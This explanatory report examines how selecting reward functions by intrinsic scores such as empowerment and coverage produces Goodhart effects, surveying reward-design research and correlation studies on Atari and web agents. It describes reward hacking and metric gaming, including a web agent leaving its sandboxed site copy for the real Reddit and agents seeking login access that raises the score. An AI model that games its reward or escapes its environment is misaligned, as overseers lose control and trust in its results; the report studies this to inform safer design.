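# Goodhart effects when reward generators are selected by intrinsic scores

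## How reward functions are generated and scored

In automated reward design, a computer program writes the reward function for a learning system, a job engineers usually do themselves. In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a simulated robot, acts in an environment step by step and receives a number, the reward, at each step. The reward function is the rule that determines this number for each situation. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. The learning algorithm takes the reward function as given, whether or not the function rewards desirable behaviour.

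A reward generator proposes reward functions. It can be a search over small programs, a neural network, or a language model that writes code. An inner loop trains a policy on each reward function. An outer loop ranks the reward functions by fitness, a number computed from the trained policy, then selects among them and often tries variations on the winners in a further round. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reimplements 14 published methods in a common framework and finds this cycle of proposing, training, evaluating and revising in most of them, including Eureka, where a language model writes the reward functions.

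The fitness usually measures success at some task, but it can also be a general quantity, such as how much the policy controls or how many different things it encounters. A strong search for such a quantity could find reward functions that score very well but train useless or harmful behaviour.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the problem its general form. They took evolution as their model: animals find some things rewarding from birth, and natural selection settled which things by their effect on reproduction. In the abstract, the problem is to choose a reward function R, from some set of candidates, so as to maximise

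E[F(A(R))]

Here A is the learning agent, A(R) is the behaviour that results when it trains on R, and F is the fitness. E is the average over chance and over the environments the agent may face. In the 2009 version, F scores the agent's whole lifetime, including its poor performance early in learning, while many later systems score only the finished policy.

The formula does not require R to resemble F, and in the first experiment the best R differed from F. An agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many of them beat the best function that depended only on hunger,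 and all of these penalised thirst. Performance depended heavily on the size of the penalty. It peaked at 0.04, and some functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agents did not eat often enough.

In a second experiment, the outer loop searched 54,000 reward functions for agents whose food was hidden in boxes. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function there gave a small reward for opening them, so the agents had already learned to open them when the food arrived. Singh, Lewis and colleagues add in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment from 2010, that other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time but eat less. Time with the boxes open and time free of thirst both rise with eating up to a point, but if the outer loop had ranked candidates by either measure,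 it would have picked reward functions whose agents ate badly.

These searches were brute force. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), Niekum and colleagues instead evolved programs that compute rewards. Their aim was to make the search scale, according to Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021). Muszyński and colleagues ran their own search in the video game Pong, over only eight reward functions and with three different goals. When the goal was to lose as many points as possible, the surviving function always returned zero. A network that learns nothing loses at Pong, so a reward function that gives it nothing to learn from does well by that fitness measure.

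*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) moved the problem from evolution to engineering, with one reward function for the designer's goals and another to guide the agent. If the candidates include the designer's own function, the best candidate can never do worse than it by the designer's standard. Sorg traces the gains to the agent's limits: a reward function can make up for short planning, a poor model of the world or too little time to learn. In one environment, the designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1.0, but fishing takes far longer to learn. The best reward function trained the agent to eat worms when it had 25,000 steps or fewer, and to fish when it had 26,000 or more. The designer's values didn't change, so the right reward function depends on the learner as well as on the goal.

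### Scores that refer to no task

In all these searches, someone had to supply F, which requires a task and a way to measure success at it. Many kinds of behaviour have no such measure. People can judge policies by eye, but they are slow, and an outer loop may produce thousands of policies. Designers may also want an agent that is ready for tasks nobody has chosen yet, as the box-openers were ready for food.

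An intrinsic score is a fitness measure that doesn't depend on a task or a human judge. Candidate scores come from research on intrinsic motivation, which tries to give agents something like curiosity. According to Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, the main attraction of intrinsic motivation is that it needs no expert supervision and so transfers easily between environments. Most of that research uses the score in the inner loop, to reward the agent directly, whereas here it is used in the outer loop, to select reward generators. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, allows for both uses of empowerment, to select among models and to guide an agent's actions.

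Three scores recur in what follows, and all of them build on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy, H(X), measures uncertainty about X in bits. If X has n equally likely values, H(X) is log₂ n, so an image drawn from 1,024 equally likely images carries 10 bits. The mutual information between X and Y, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

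Coverage is how many states or observations a policy reaches, and how evenly it reaches them. A common version is the entropy H(O) of the observations O that the policy produces. A simpler version counts the distinct states the policy visits.

Empowerment is the largest mutual information that an agent can create between its actions and what it later observes. For a sequence of actions A that starts in state s,

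Emp(s) = max I(A;O|s) = max [H(O|s) − H(O|A,s)]

where the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions. Klyubin and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2005, treated the agent's actions as a signal sent into the environment and the later observation as the signal received. The first term grows with the variety of outcomes, and the second subtracts whatever variety the actions do not explain. To get a fitness from this, one can average Emp(s) over the states that the trained policy visits. The maximum has an odd consequence: an agent gets credit for what it could do from where it stands, whether or not it ever does it.

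Information gain measures how much experience reduces uncertainty about how the environment works. It equals H(Θ) − H(Θ|D), where H is entropy, Θ is the unknown rules of the environment, and D is the experience so far.

### A room, a screen and a keypad

The three differ in a small example. A robot can spend its time in one of three places, each shut off from the others. The first is a four-by-four room of 16 cells, where the robot observes only which cell it is in. The second has a screen that shows an image every ten steps, picked uniformly at random from a set of 1,024. The third has a keypad with two keys, and each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten presses brings up a different image. One reward function rewards walking around the room, another rewards watching the screen, and a third rewards playing with the keypad.

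A policy that visits all 16 cells of the room equally often has an observation entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the maximum for any policy in the room. Any cell is at most six moves from any other, so the robot can choose which cell it ends in after ten steps, and ten-step empowerment is also 4 bits. In front of the screen, the entropy is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, but the robot's actions don't help predict the image, so its empowerment over the screen is 10 − 10 = 0 bits. At the keypad, the actions fully determine the image, so empowerment is 10 − 0 = 10 bits. A policy that tries all the sequences equally often also has an observation entropy of 10 bits.

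| The reward function pays for | Observation entropy | Ten-step empowerment | Information gain once the rule is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| walking the room | at most 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 |
| watching the screen | 10 bits | 0 | 0 |
| playing with the keypad | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |

An outer loop that selects for coverage picks either device over the room, and one that selects for empowerment picks the keypad. If the designer wanted a robot that moves around well, both loops have selected a degenerate reward, meaning a reward function whose trained policy scores high on the fitness but lacks the quality the fitness was meant to indicate.

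Information gain does better here, at least in the long run. If the robot already knows that the images on the screen are random, it gains no information by watching them. It does gain information from the keypad at first. If every way of matching sequences to images is equally likely at the outset, learning the whole match yields log₂(1,024!), or about 8,769 bits. After that, the score stops rising, however long the robot keeps pressing keys. A search that scores only the early part of training would still favour the keypad.

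The result also depends on Θ being the rules. In active inference, a Bayesian theory of action that Kiefer discusses, information gain concerns the hidden state of the world at a given moment. If the image on the screen counts as part of that state, every new image yields another 10 bits, without limit. Maximum occupancy, another proposal that Kiefer analyses, can directly reward uncertainty about the next state given the current state and action. Under that objective, each new image adds 10 bits of reward because the robot cannot control the screen.

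The screen is a version of the noisy TV, a standard problem in curiosity research in which a source of endless unpredictable observations attracts agents rewarded for novelty or surprise. Schmidhuber, whom Singh and colleagues credit with first suggesting curiosity rewards, encountered the problem in the early 1990s. An agent rewarded for its own prediction errors can collect reward forever from pure noise, so Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead. In 2018 Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents driven by prediction error then learned to reach the goal much more slowly. Empowerment avoids the plain noisy TV problem because it subtracts whatever the agent does not control, but this does not protect it against the keypad.

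### Goodhart effects

Both devices are instances of Goodhart's law, named for the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal G and its proxy measure M, and they distinguish four kinds.

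Noise in the score is enough to cause the regressional kind. If M is G plus a random error, selecting the highest M also favors large errors, so the winner's true quality falls short of its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In a reward search, the error may come from a lucky training run, and the highest-scoring of 3,240 candidates will usually have had some luck. If the errors are normally distributed, harder selection still finds better candidates, but the improvement is smaller than the scores suggest. By contrast, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M. A larger search will tend to find candidates with more extreme errors from that tail.

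Extremal Goodhart effects arise when selection pushes M into a range where its old relationship to G no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is wind speed, whose relationship to height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. The keypad is another example. Among robots that walk about the room, more empowerment means more places within reach, which is a sensible thing to want. But walking about the room can provide at most 4 bits, so any reward function that scores higher must get the rest from the keypad, the only other source in this world. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal effects harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

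A causal Goodhart effect occurs when someone acts on the world to raise the measure and breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher drills pupils in test-taking. An adversarial effect involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. An outer loop selects but does not itself intervene, so regressional and extremal effects are the first to expect. Causal effects can arise through the trained policies, which act on the world and may alter whatever the score is computed from. An adversarial effect would need an agent that gains from a high score, and a language model trained on the fitness of its proposals could become one.

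### What theory says about proxy rewards

Reinforcement learning results on imperfect measures concern the simpler case in which one policy trains on one proxy reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), call a proxy and a true reward function hackable if changing the policy can raise the return on one while lowering it on the other. For example, suppose the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. But a proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

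Safe proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not avoid this result. For any finite set of policies, however, there are unhackable pairs that meet neither condition.

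An outer loop compares finitely many policies, but the theorem for that case shows only that some safe proxy exists and gives no reason to think that empowerment or coverage is one. The proofs also rely on return being linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, and entropy is not linear in those frequencies. The results therefore apply to the reward functions in the inner loop, but not directly to an intrinsic score in the outer one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking.

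Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often Goodhart effects occur. They generated small environments of several kinds, drew a true reward function at random for each, and built proxies at varying distances from it. As they optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, the true return first rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

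Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and together these points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy's return is how far it lies in that direction. Training on the proxy moves the policy along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true return as long as the angle between the proxy and true directions is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it. Moving in this new direction may lower the true return even while the proxy return keeps rising. Each further face changes the policy's direction again, which may also cause the true return to fall.

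Karwowski and colleagues use this to derive a rule for when to stop training. Given an upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward, training should end once the gain in proxy return per unit of distance falls below a threshold set by that limit. The rule prevented the decline in all their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

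### What a reward generator adds

When a reward generator is used, the policy is never trained on the fitness score. The robot at the keypad presses keys because its reward function rewards key presses, not because it is trained to increase its empowerment. The outer loop keeps that function because the resulting policy scored well. Somebody who examined the robot for signs of gaming the score would find an agent doing what its reward function rewards, because the exploitation happens in the search over reward functions.

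A mismatch can arise in three places. First, the score may differ from what people wanted, as with the keypad. Second, the reward function may differ from the score, because it only has to produce high fitness in the environments used in the search. A penalty for thirst, for example, doesn't improve fitness where thirsty agents can eat. Third, a policy rarely maximises its reward function perfectly, and the outer loop scores the policy that training produces. This is why the empty reward function scored best when the goal was to lose at Pong. In Sorg's environment, a slightly longer horizon changed the winning reward function from one that favoured worms to one that favoured fish. A reward function selected with a weak learner may therefore train quite different behaviour in a stronger one.

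The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues cannot be applied to the outer loop unchanged. It assumes a single path of gradual improvement, but the outer loop jumps between policies trained on unrelated reward functions. The rule also requires an angle between two reward functions, which is undefined when one of them is replaced by an intrinsic score such as entropy.

Sometimes the score is measured wrongly, for example by an estimator that gives a positive value when there is no control, and a better estimator fixes that. From here on, this report addresses the harder problem of a score whose true maximum is worthless. The keypad does give the robot 10 bits of control, so more careful measurement would not lower its score.

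## Do intrinsic scores track ability? Two correlation studies

The keypad example is invented, and a designer could reasonably reply that few real environments contain anything like it. If agents with high coverage or empowerment are usually capable, selecting for these scores should mostly find good reward functions. Two studies measured how strongly the scores correlate with ability, one in video games and one with language models that browse the web and use software tools. Both studies found positive correlations and are the best evidence for using intrinsic scores as a standard.

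### Seven agents and four games

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) compared intrinsic scores without training a new agent for each one. They recorded what a set of ordinary agents saw and did, then computed the scores from the recordings. They used the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, and a Minecraft task in which the player chops wood.

Seven agents played the Atari games. One did nothing, one acted at random, and one trained on the game's reward with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The other four used ICM or RND, two curiosity methods that reward an agent for observations it predicts badly. For each method, one agent trained on curiosity alone and another on curiosity plus the game's reward. The ICM agents did not play Minecraft, so the study covers 26 agent-game pairs and 2.1 billion time steps.

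To make observations countable, Matusch and colleagues shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four possible values each. They then tallied how often each image X and action A led to each next image X′. Input entropy, their version of coverage, is H(X). For information gain, they started with uniform beliefs about which image follows each image and action, and measured how far the recorded transitions narrowed those beliefs. Their empowerment looks one step ahead:

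I(A;X′|X) = H(A|X) − H(A|X,X′)

Unlike the original definition, this version does not take a maximum over possible actions, so it measures the control an agent exercised rather than the control available to it. Its value cannot exceed H(A|X), so a policy that always takes the same action in a given situation scores zero, however skilled it is.

They compared each score with the game's reward and with human similarity. Human similarity is the number of distinct images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw.

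| Score | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |

Task reward correlates with human similarity at 0.67, less strongly than input entropy and information gain do. Matusch and colleagues therefore recommend intrinsic scores to designers who want agents that behave like human players. But their similarity measure uses only the images people saw, not their actions, so it is related to coverage. A correlation between this measure and coverage is less surprising than one between coverage and skill would be.

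The correlation between information gain and task reward also depends heavily on the estimator. It is −0.44 when the beliefs update on every recorded transition. The 0.49 comes from counting each distinct transition once, on the grounds that a repeat adds no information in a nearly deterministic game. Counted this way, information gain is close to being another measure of coverage, and its correlation with input entropy is 0.95.

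### The top scorer in each game

An outer loop compares policies within one environment, so the results for single games matter more than the pooled results. In Montezuma's Revenge, the correlation between empowerment and reward is 0.00. The ICM agent trained on curiosity alone had the highest empowerment and earned no reward. The agent with the highest reward, RND with the game's reward added, had about half as much empowerment. Matusch and colleagues point out that many actions in this game change the screen in ways unrelated to the task.

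Their published values also show which agent an outer loop would have kept if it had been choosing among these agents. In every game, the agent with the highest input entropy also has the highest information gain.

| Game | Highest empowerment | Its rank by reward | Highest entropy and information gain | Its rank by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | random actions | 6th of 7 | ICM with game reward | 1st of 7 |
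| Seaquest | PPO | 3rd of 7 | RND, curiosity only | 6th of 7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | ICM, curiosity only | joint last of 7 | RND, curiosity only | 3rd of 7 |
| Minecraft | RND with game reward | 4th of 5 | random actions | joint 2nd of 5 |

The best agent never ranks first on empowerment, and it ranks first once on the other two scores. The random agent ranks first on empowerment in Breakout because almost every action moves the paddle and random play uses all the actions. It ranks first on entropy in Minecraft because turning the camera produces new images. Its entropy there is 23.4 bits, close to the 23.5 bits that 12 million frames with no repeats would give.

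The agent that does nothing also raises the correlations, since it scores at or near the bottom on every measure. Without it, the correlation between empowerment and reward falls from 0.48 to −0.32 in Breakout and from 0.00 to −0.33 in Montezuma's Revenge, but only from 0.61 to 0.53 in Seaquest. Six agents are far too few to establish a negative relationship. Still, much of the positive correlation in Breakout comes from the difference between the inactive agent and the rest, which an outer loop could detect without an information-theoretic score.

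### Language models on the web

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, applied the idea to agents that read and write text. Counting doesn't work for text because the same situation can be worded in countless ways. Their method, EELMA, instead turns each text into a short list of numbers and trains two predictors to tell what the agent later observed apart from a batch of decoys. One predictor receives only the current observation, and the other also receives the agent's action. The more the action helps, the higher the estimated empowerment. Like the Atari study, EELMA measures the control that the agent exercised, which Song and colleagues call effective empowerment, but it does so over a random number of steps into the future.

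They first checked the method on a small grid and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate empowerment directly. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct values. Next they ran four models through WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. They measured ability by discounted reward, which gives less credit for a success that takes more steps. Empowerment correlated with discounted reward at 0.83 to 0.94 on a code-hosting site, a forum and a shop's administration pages. It had no clear relationship with reward on the shop's public pages, perhaps because those tasks depended on reasoning about prices.

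These correlations use four models per site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the rank correlation is 0.39, still higher than for the simpler diversity measures Song and colleagues tried, none of which exceeded 0.16.

The choice of discounted reward also matters. On the forum, OpenAI's o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and the smaller GPT-4o-mini completed 5 of 106, but GPT-4o-mini had slightly more empowerment (0.42 bits against 0.39). A designer who chose between them by empowerment would have kept the model that completed fewer tasks.

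Two of the failures resemble the keypad. In 40% of its runs on the forum, Qwen2.5-32B left the copy for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit. It reached many new pages and scored well on empowerment while failing its tasks. The other failure arose in τ-bench, a customer-service test in which agents call software tools. In the airline part, larger Qwen models had both more empowerment and more reward. In the retail part, where every model failed at least 93% of the tasks, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls, and each kind returned a different error message, so their actions did determine what they saw next.

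In another test, GPT-4o had to find a username and password to use the shop's administration pages. Typing a valid password scored 0.15 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.11. (True mutual information can't be negative, but this estimate can.) Song and colleagues think the score could help with monitoring, because it flags moments when an agent gains access. An outer loop that selected for the score would favour reward functions whose agents seek such access, whether or not the task calls for it.

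### A bound with demanding assumptions

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a link. They adapt a theorem by Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, who studied assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment:

√E ≤ (β/e) J

Here E is effective empowerment, J is the agent's average reward over many possible goals, β is how reliably the agent prefers better actions, and e is Euler's number. For a given β, high empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward.

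The guarantee holds only for long horizons and under three assumptions. Every state must be reachable. Rewards must be spread uniformly over the states, so that each state is equally likely to be what someone wants. The agent must be Boltzmann-rational, meaning it pursues whichever reward it has been given and chooses better courses of action exponentially more often.

Under the assumption about rewards, the keypad robot is the more capable one. Each of the keypad's 1,024 images is a possible goal, and the room has only 16 cells, so most goals drawn at random would concern images. But someone who wants a robot that moves around well would not choose its goals at random.

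The theorem's rationality assumption excludes most of the policies an outer loop produces. In the proof, actions carry information about the distant future because they reveal the agent's goal. A policy trained on a single reward function has the same goal every time, so the theorem does not apply to it.

### From correlation to selection

Suppose, even so, that a correlation of 0.41 between empowerment and ability holds for the policies in some outer loop, and that the two are jointly normal. The policy with the highest score among n candidates then has an expected ability of

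ρ × m(n)

standard deviations above average, where ρ is the correlation and m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 candidates m(n) is 1.766, so the expected gain is 0.41 × 1.766 = 0.72 standard deviations. The winner still has roughly one chance in five of being below average. With 3,240 candidates, as many as Singh and colleagues tried in their first experiment, the gain rises to about 1.5.

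So even a mediocre score helps, and under these assumptions a larger search never hurts. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that in the jointly normal case, ability keeps rising with the score even if the errors depend on ability. The correlation among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but the paper calls this effect benign because selection still works. Selection fails only if the relationship between score and ability changes among extreme scorers.

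In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as ability plus an independent error and study how the average ability of those selected changes as the required score rises. If the error is light-tailed, meaning roughly that extreme values become rare faster than exponentially, this average grows without limit, provided that ability itself has no upper limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and ability has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average falls back to that of the whole population.

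*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into this paper, explains the difference. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five. Very large values of either component are so rare that a high total most likely comes from moderately large values of both. With heavy tails, a high total is more likely to come from one enormous error than from two moderately large contributions, so a strict threshold mostly selects enormous errors.

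*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that when errors are thick-tailed, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.99, this limit is about 14% of candidates, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With a correlation of 0.41, the limit is 220%, so under this rule any selection may be counterproductive.

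### When errors depend on ability

Independence is a strong assumption, as the post acknowledges. A commenter objects that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions, which is unlike random noise. The keypad fits that description, since the robot's score there has no noise.

Errors that depend on ability can undermine selection even when their tails are light. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, ability is standard normal. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average receive normal errors with a variance of 4, and everyone else is scored without error. The correlation between score and ability is 0.52, higher than empowerment's in the Atari study. Candidates who score above 1, the top 37%, have an average ability of 0.74. The average is only 0.34 among those who score above 3, the top 5%, because nearly all of them are candidates of near-average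 ability with large positive errors.

As selection gets stricter, the ability of the selected candidates approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better of the ordinary candidates need slightly less luck to be selected. Their point still holds, since ability levels off instead of growing without limit, as it would if the same errors were spread independently over all candidates.

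Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which heavy-tailed errors are largest for the least able candidates and selection drives ability to its minimum.

Checking the tails of a score on ordinary samples may not reveal any of this. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks that learn to rate a language model's answers, and found mostly light-tailed scores. But earlier work had found that optimising such models too hard lowers the true quality of the answers. They suspect this happens because errors and quality depend on each other.

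### What the two studies left untested

Neither study selected agents for their scores or searched for reward functions that would raise those scores further. Matusch and colleagues come closest to selecting for a score, because ICM and RND reward novelty and so push an agent towards high input entropy. In Seaquest, the two agents trained on curiosity alone had the highest entropy but earned about as much reward as random play. The language models that Song and colleagues studied were pursuing tasks set in their prompts. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment could encourage gaming of the metric.

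A correlation measured in one population also may not hold in another. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true reward under a particular base policy. Under ordinary human driving, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes. But a policy optimised for average speed can do worse than ordinary drivers on the true reward, which the paper calls reward hacking. In the Atari study, the base population is seven familiar agents. An outer loop that searches thousands of reward functions will find policies unlike any of them, and it keeps the ones with unusual scores.

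The scores also had few chances to go wrong in these games. Matusch and colleagues report that over 80% of the pairs of image and action had only one successor. This somewhat overstates how predictable the games are, because a pair that occurs once has one successor by definition. But none of the four games contains a deliberate noisy TV, and one-step empowerment measures only the effects of a single action, so a ten-press keypad could not inflate it. It cannot exceed 2 bits in Breakout, which has four actions. The web offered more opportunities for the scores to go wrong, and one of the four models reached the real Reddit without any selection for empowerment.

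## Searching for reward programs that maximise coverage

The two correlation studies scored existing agents, whereas Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for high-scoring reward programs in *Meta-learning Curiosity Algorithms*. Their outer loop tried about 26,000 small programs that compute rewards, trained an agent on each, and ranked the programs by how much of a room the agent visited. The best programs also helped agents in quite different environments, and the paper reports no degenerate reward among them. A smaller search from November 2026 selected a reward that helped agents learn but ruined their learning once they had access to a shortcut that was missing from the search.

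### A language for curiosity

The fixed tables that Singh and colleagues searched in their first experiment would work poorly for curiosity, because a place stops being new after a few visits. Alet and colleagues therefore searched over programs with a memory. At each step, a program receives the current state, the action and the next state, and returns the agent's reward.

Each program combines operations from a list of nearly three dozen, according to MIT News' *Automating the search for entirely new “curiosity” algorithms*. Some operations do arithmetic, while others store recent inputs, look up the nearest stored example or draw a random number. The most important are neural networks. A program can also contain a loss, a number that measures how badly a network performs, and after every step the system adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The weights then hold a summary of what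 the agent has seen.

RND, one of the curiosity methods in the Atari study, uses two networks that each turn the next state into a list of 32 numbers. The first keeps its random initial weights, and the second learns to copy the first one's output. The distance between the two lists is both the second network's loss and the agent's reward. In places the agent visits often, the copy becomes accurate and the reward shrinks, so the agent gets more reward by going elsewhere.

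A program may use at most seven operations, which keeps it readable and the search feasible. It also contains nothing specific to one environment. When a program needs a network that takes in the state, the system supplies one that processes images in a grid world or joint positions in a robot, so the same program runs in both.

Before training any agents, Alet and colleagues screened out two kinds of useless program. They found duplicates by running programs on the same made-up data and comparing the outputs. They also discarded programs whose loss a network could minimise without looking at the data. For example, if the loss is |NN(s)|², where NN is a network and s is the state, the network can bring the loss to zero by outputting zero for every state. Its weights then hold no information about where the agent has been. To detect such cases, the researchers treated the inputs as uncontrollable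 and assumed that each network could become any function. They discarded a program if some choice of functions could, whatever the inputs, bring its loss to zero or push it without limit below zero. About 52,000 programs remained.

Such a loss is itself a small Goodhart problem, since the network minimises it without learning anything. Removing these programs mainly saves computing time and does little to protect the outer loop. A degenerate reward scores well on the fitness measure, whereas a program that remembers nothing would probably score badly and be rejected anyway.

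### The search in a grid world

The agents lived for 2,500 steps in a room divided into cells. They saw the room as an image and could move forward or turn left or right. Their only reward came from the program. The program's fitness was the simpler version of coverage, which counts the distinct cells an agent visits in its lifetime.

To save time, Alet and colleagues predicted each program's fitness from how often it used each operation, by averaging the results of the ten most similar programs they had already tested. The predictions had a correlation of 0.54 with the results on held-out programs. The search tried the program with the best prediction 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Earlier results suggested that testing half of the programs in this order would find 88% of the best 1%, so the search stopped after 26,000 programs. It also ended runs early if they were doing clearly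 worse than the best ones. The search took ten hours on 32 GPUs, or 13 GPU days.

Most programs did badly, and the differences among them were largely noise. Only about 130 programs, or about 0.5%, did clearly better than the rest. The top program's exact rank is probably due to luck, as the regressional Goodhart effect predicts, and a few others were statistically equal to it. But luck does not easily explain why 13 of the top 16 programs were variants of one idea.

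### How FAST works

Alet and colleagues call the winner FAST, short for Fast Action-Space Transition. It uses five operations and a single network. At each step:

1. The network takes in the next state and predicts which action the agent has just taken.
2. The system adjusts the weights to improve this prediction, so over time the network learns to imitate the agent's policy.
3. The network also makes a prediction from the current state.
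4. The reward is the distance between the two predictions.

The reward is ‖π̂(s′) − π̂(s)‖, where π̂ is the imitating network, s is the current state and s′ is the next state.

Suppose an agent usually walks forward in the open and turns left at a wall. The network predicts probabilities for forward, left and right of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the open, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 at the wall. The agent then earns √(0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.99 for a step from the open to the wall. It earns only 0.14 for a step between two open cells if the predictions are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in one and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the other. (FAST compares the network's raw outputs before they become probabilities, but probabilities simplify the arithmetic.) The reward depends on what the agent tends to do in each place, which Alet and colleagues stress is different from rewarding a change of action.

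The formula has no term for novelty. An independent re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Exploring Meta-learned Curiosity Algorithms*, points out two weaknesses. The reward is zero everywhere if the imitated policy is equally likely to take any action in every state, and it is unclear why the reward would decline as the agent explores, as a curiosity reward normally should. In the example, the agent could in principle keep earning 0.99 by returning to the same wall. The outer loop would have dropped a program that led to this in the grid world, because its coverage would have been poor, but FAST itself doesn't prevent this behaviour in other environments.

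The other three programs in the top 16 use three networks. The first gives each state a random code and never changes. The second learns to predict the code of the next state, and the third learns to work back from that prediction to the current one. The reward is the distance between the result of this round trip for the current state and the result for the next state. Alet and colleagues interpret it as a mixture of prediction errors, which are larger in unvisited places, and the difference between successive states. The ICLR Blogposts article notes that if the third network worked perfectly, only that difference would remain, and it does not fade either.

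All 16 programs therefore reward some kind of change from one step to the next. An agent in a room gets plenty of change by moving around. In front of a screen showing random images, it might get that change by standing still, at least under the three-network programs. Someone reading the code might not have noticed this problem. According to MIT News, the researchers needed time to figure out the second algorithm, although no program in the search has more than seven operations.

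### From counting cells to doing tasks

Visiting many cells in a small room is of little use in itself. Alet and colleagues wanted curiosity that helps agents learn tasks, so they moved the programs to environments with rewards of their own. This required a rule for combining the two rewards, which they found with a separate search over 2,500 candidates:

r̂ = [(1 + i − t/T) · i + (t/T) · r] / (1 + i)

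Here i is the program's reward, r is the task's reward, t is the current step and T is the length of the agent's life. At the start, r̂ equals i. At the end, if i is small, r̂ is close to r. The agent begins by exploring and gradually turns to the task.

They then tried the 2,000 best programs in lunar lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and acrobot, where it swings up a jointed arm. Agents lived for 37,500 steps in lunar lander and 50,000 in acrobot, and received lists of numbers instead of images. More than 90% of the programs that were clearly good in the grid world also did well in each new environment. The last test used two simulated robots, the ant and the hopper, over 500,000 steps. It compared the 16 best programs with three published curiosity methods, including RND, and with constant or random rewards. The ranges below extend one standard deviation either side of the mean.

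| Source of the curiosity reward | Task reward, ant | Task reward, hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random numbers | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| The 16 best programs | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Three published methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The selected programs clearly beat constant and random rewards. They also outperformed the published methods in the grid world and in acrobot, but only matched them in lunar lander and on the two robots. So some of their lead in coverage didn't carry over, as expected after selection on an imperfect score. The comparison is rough because each program and method had only two runs per robot.

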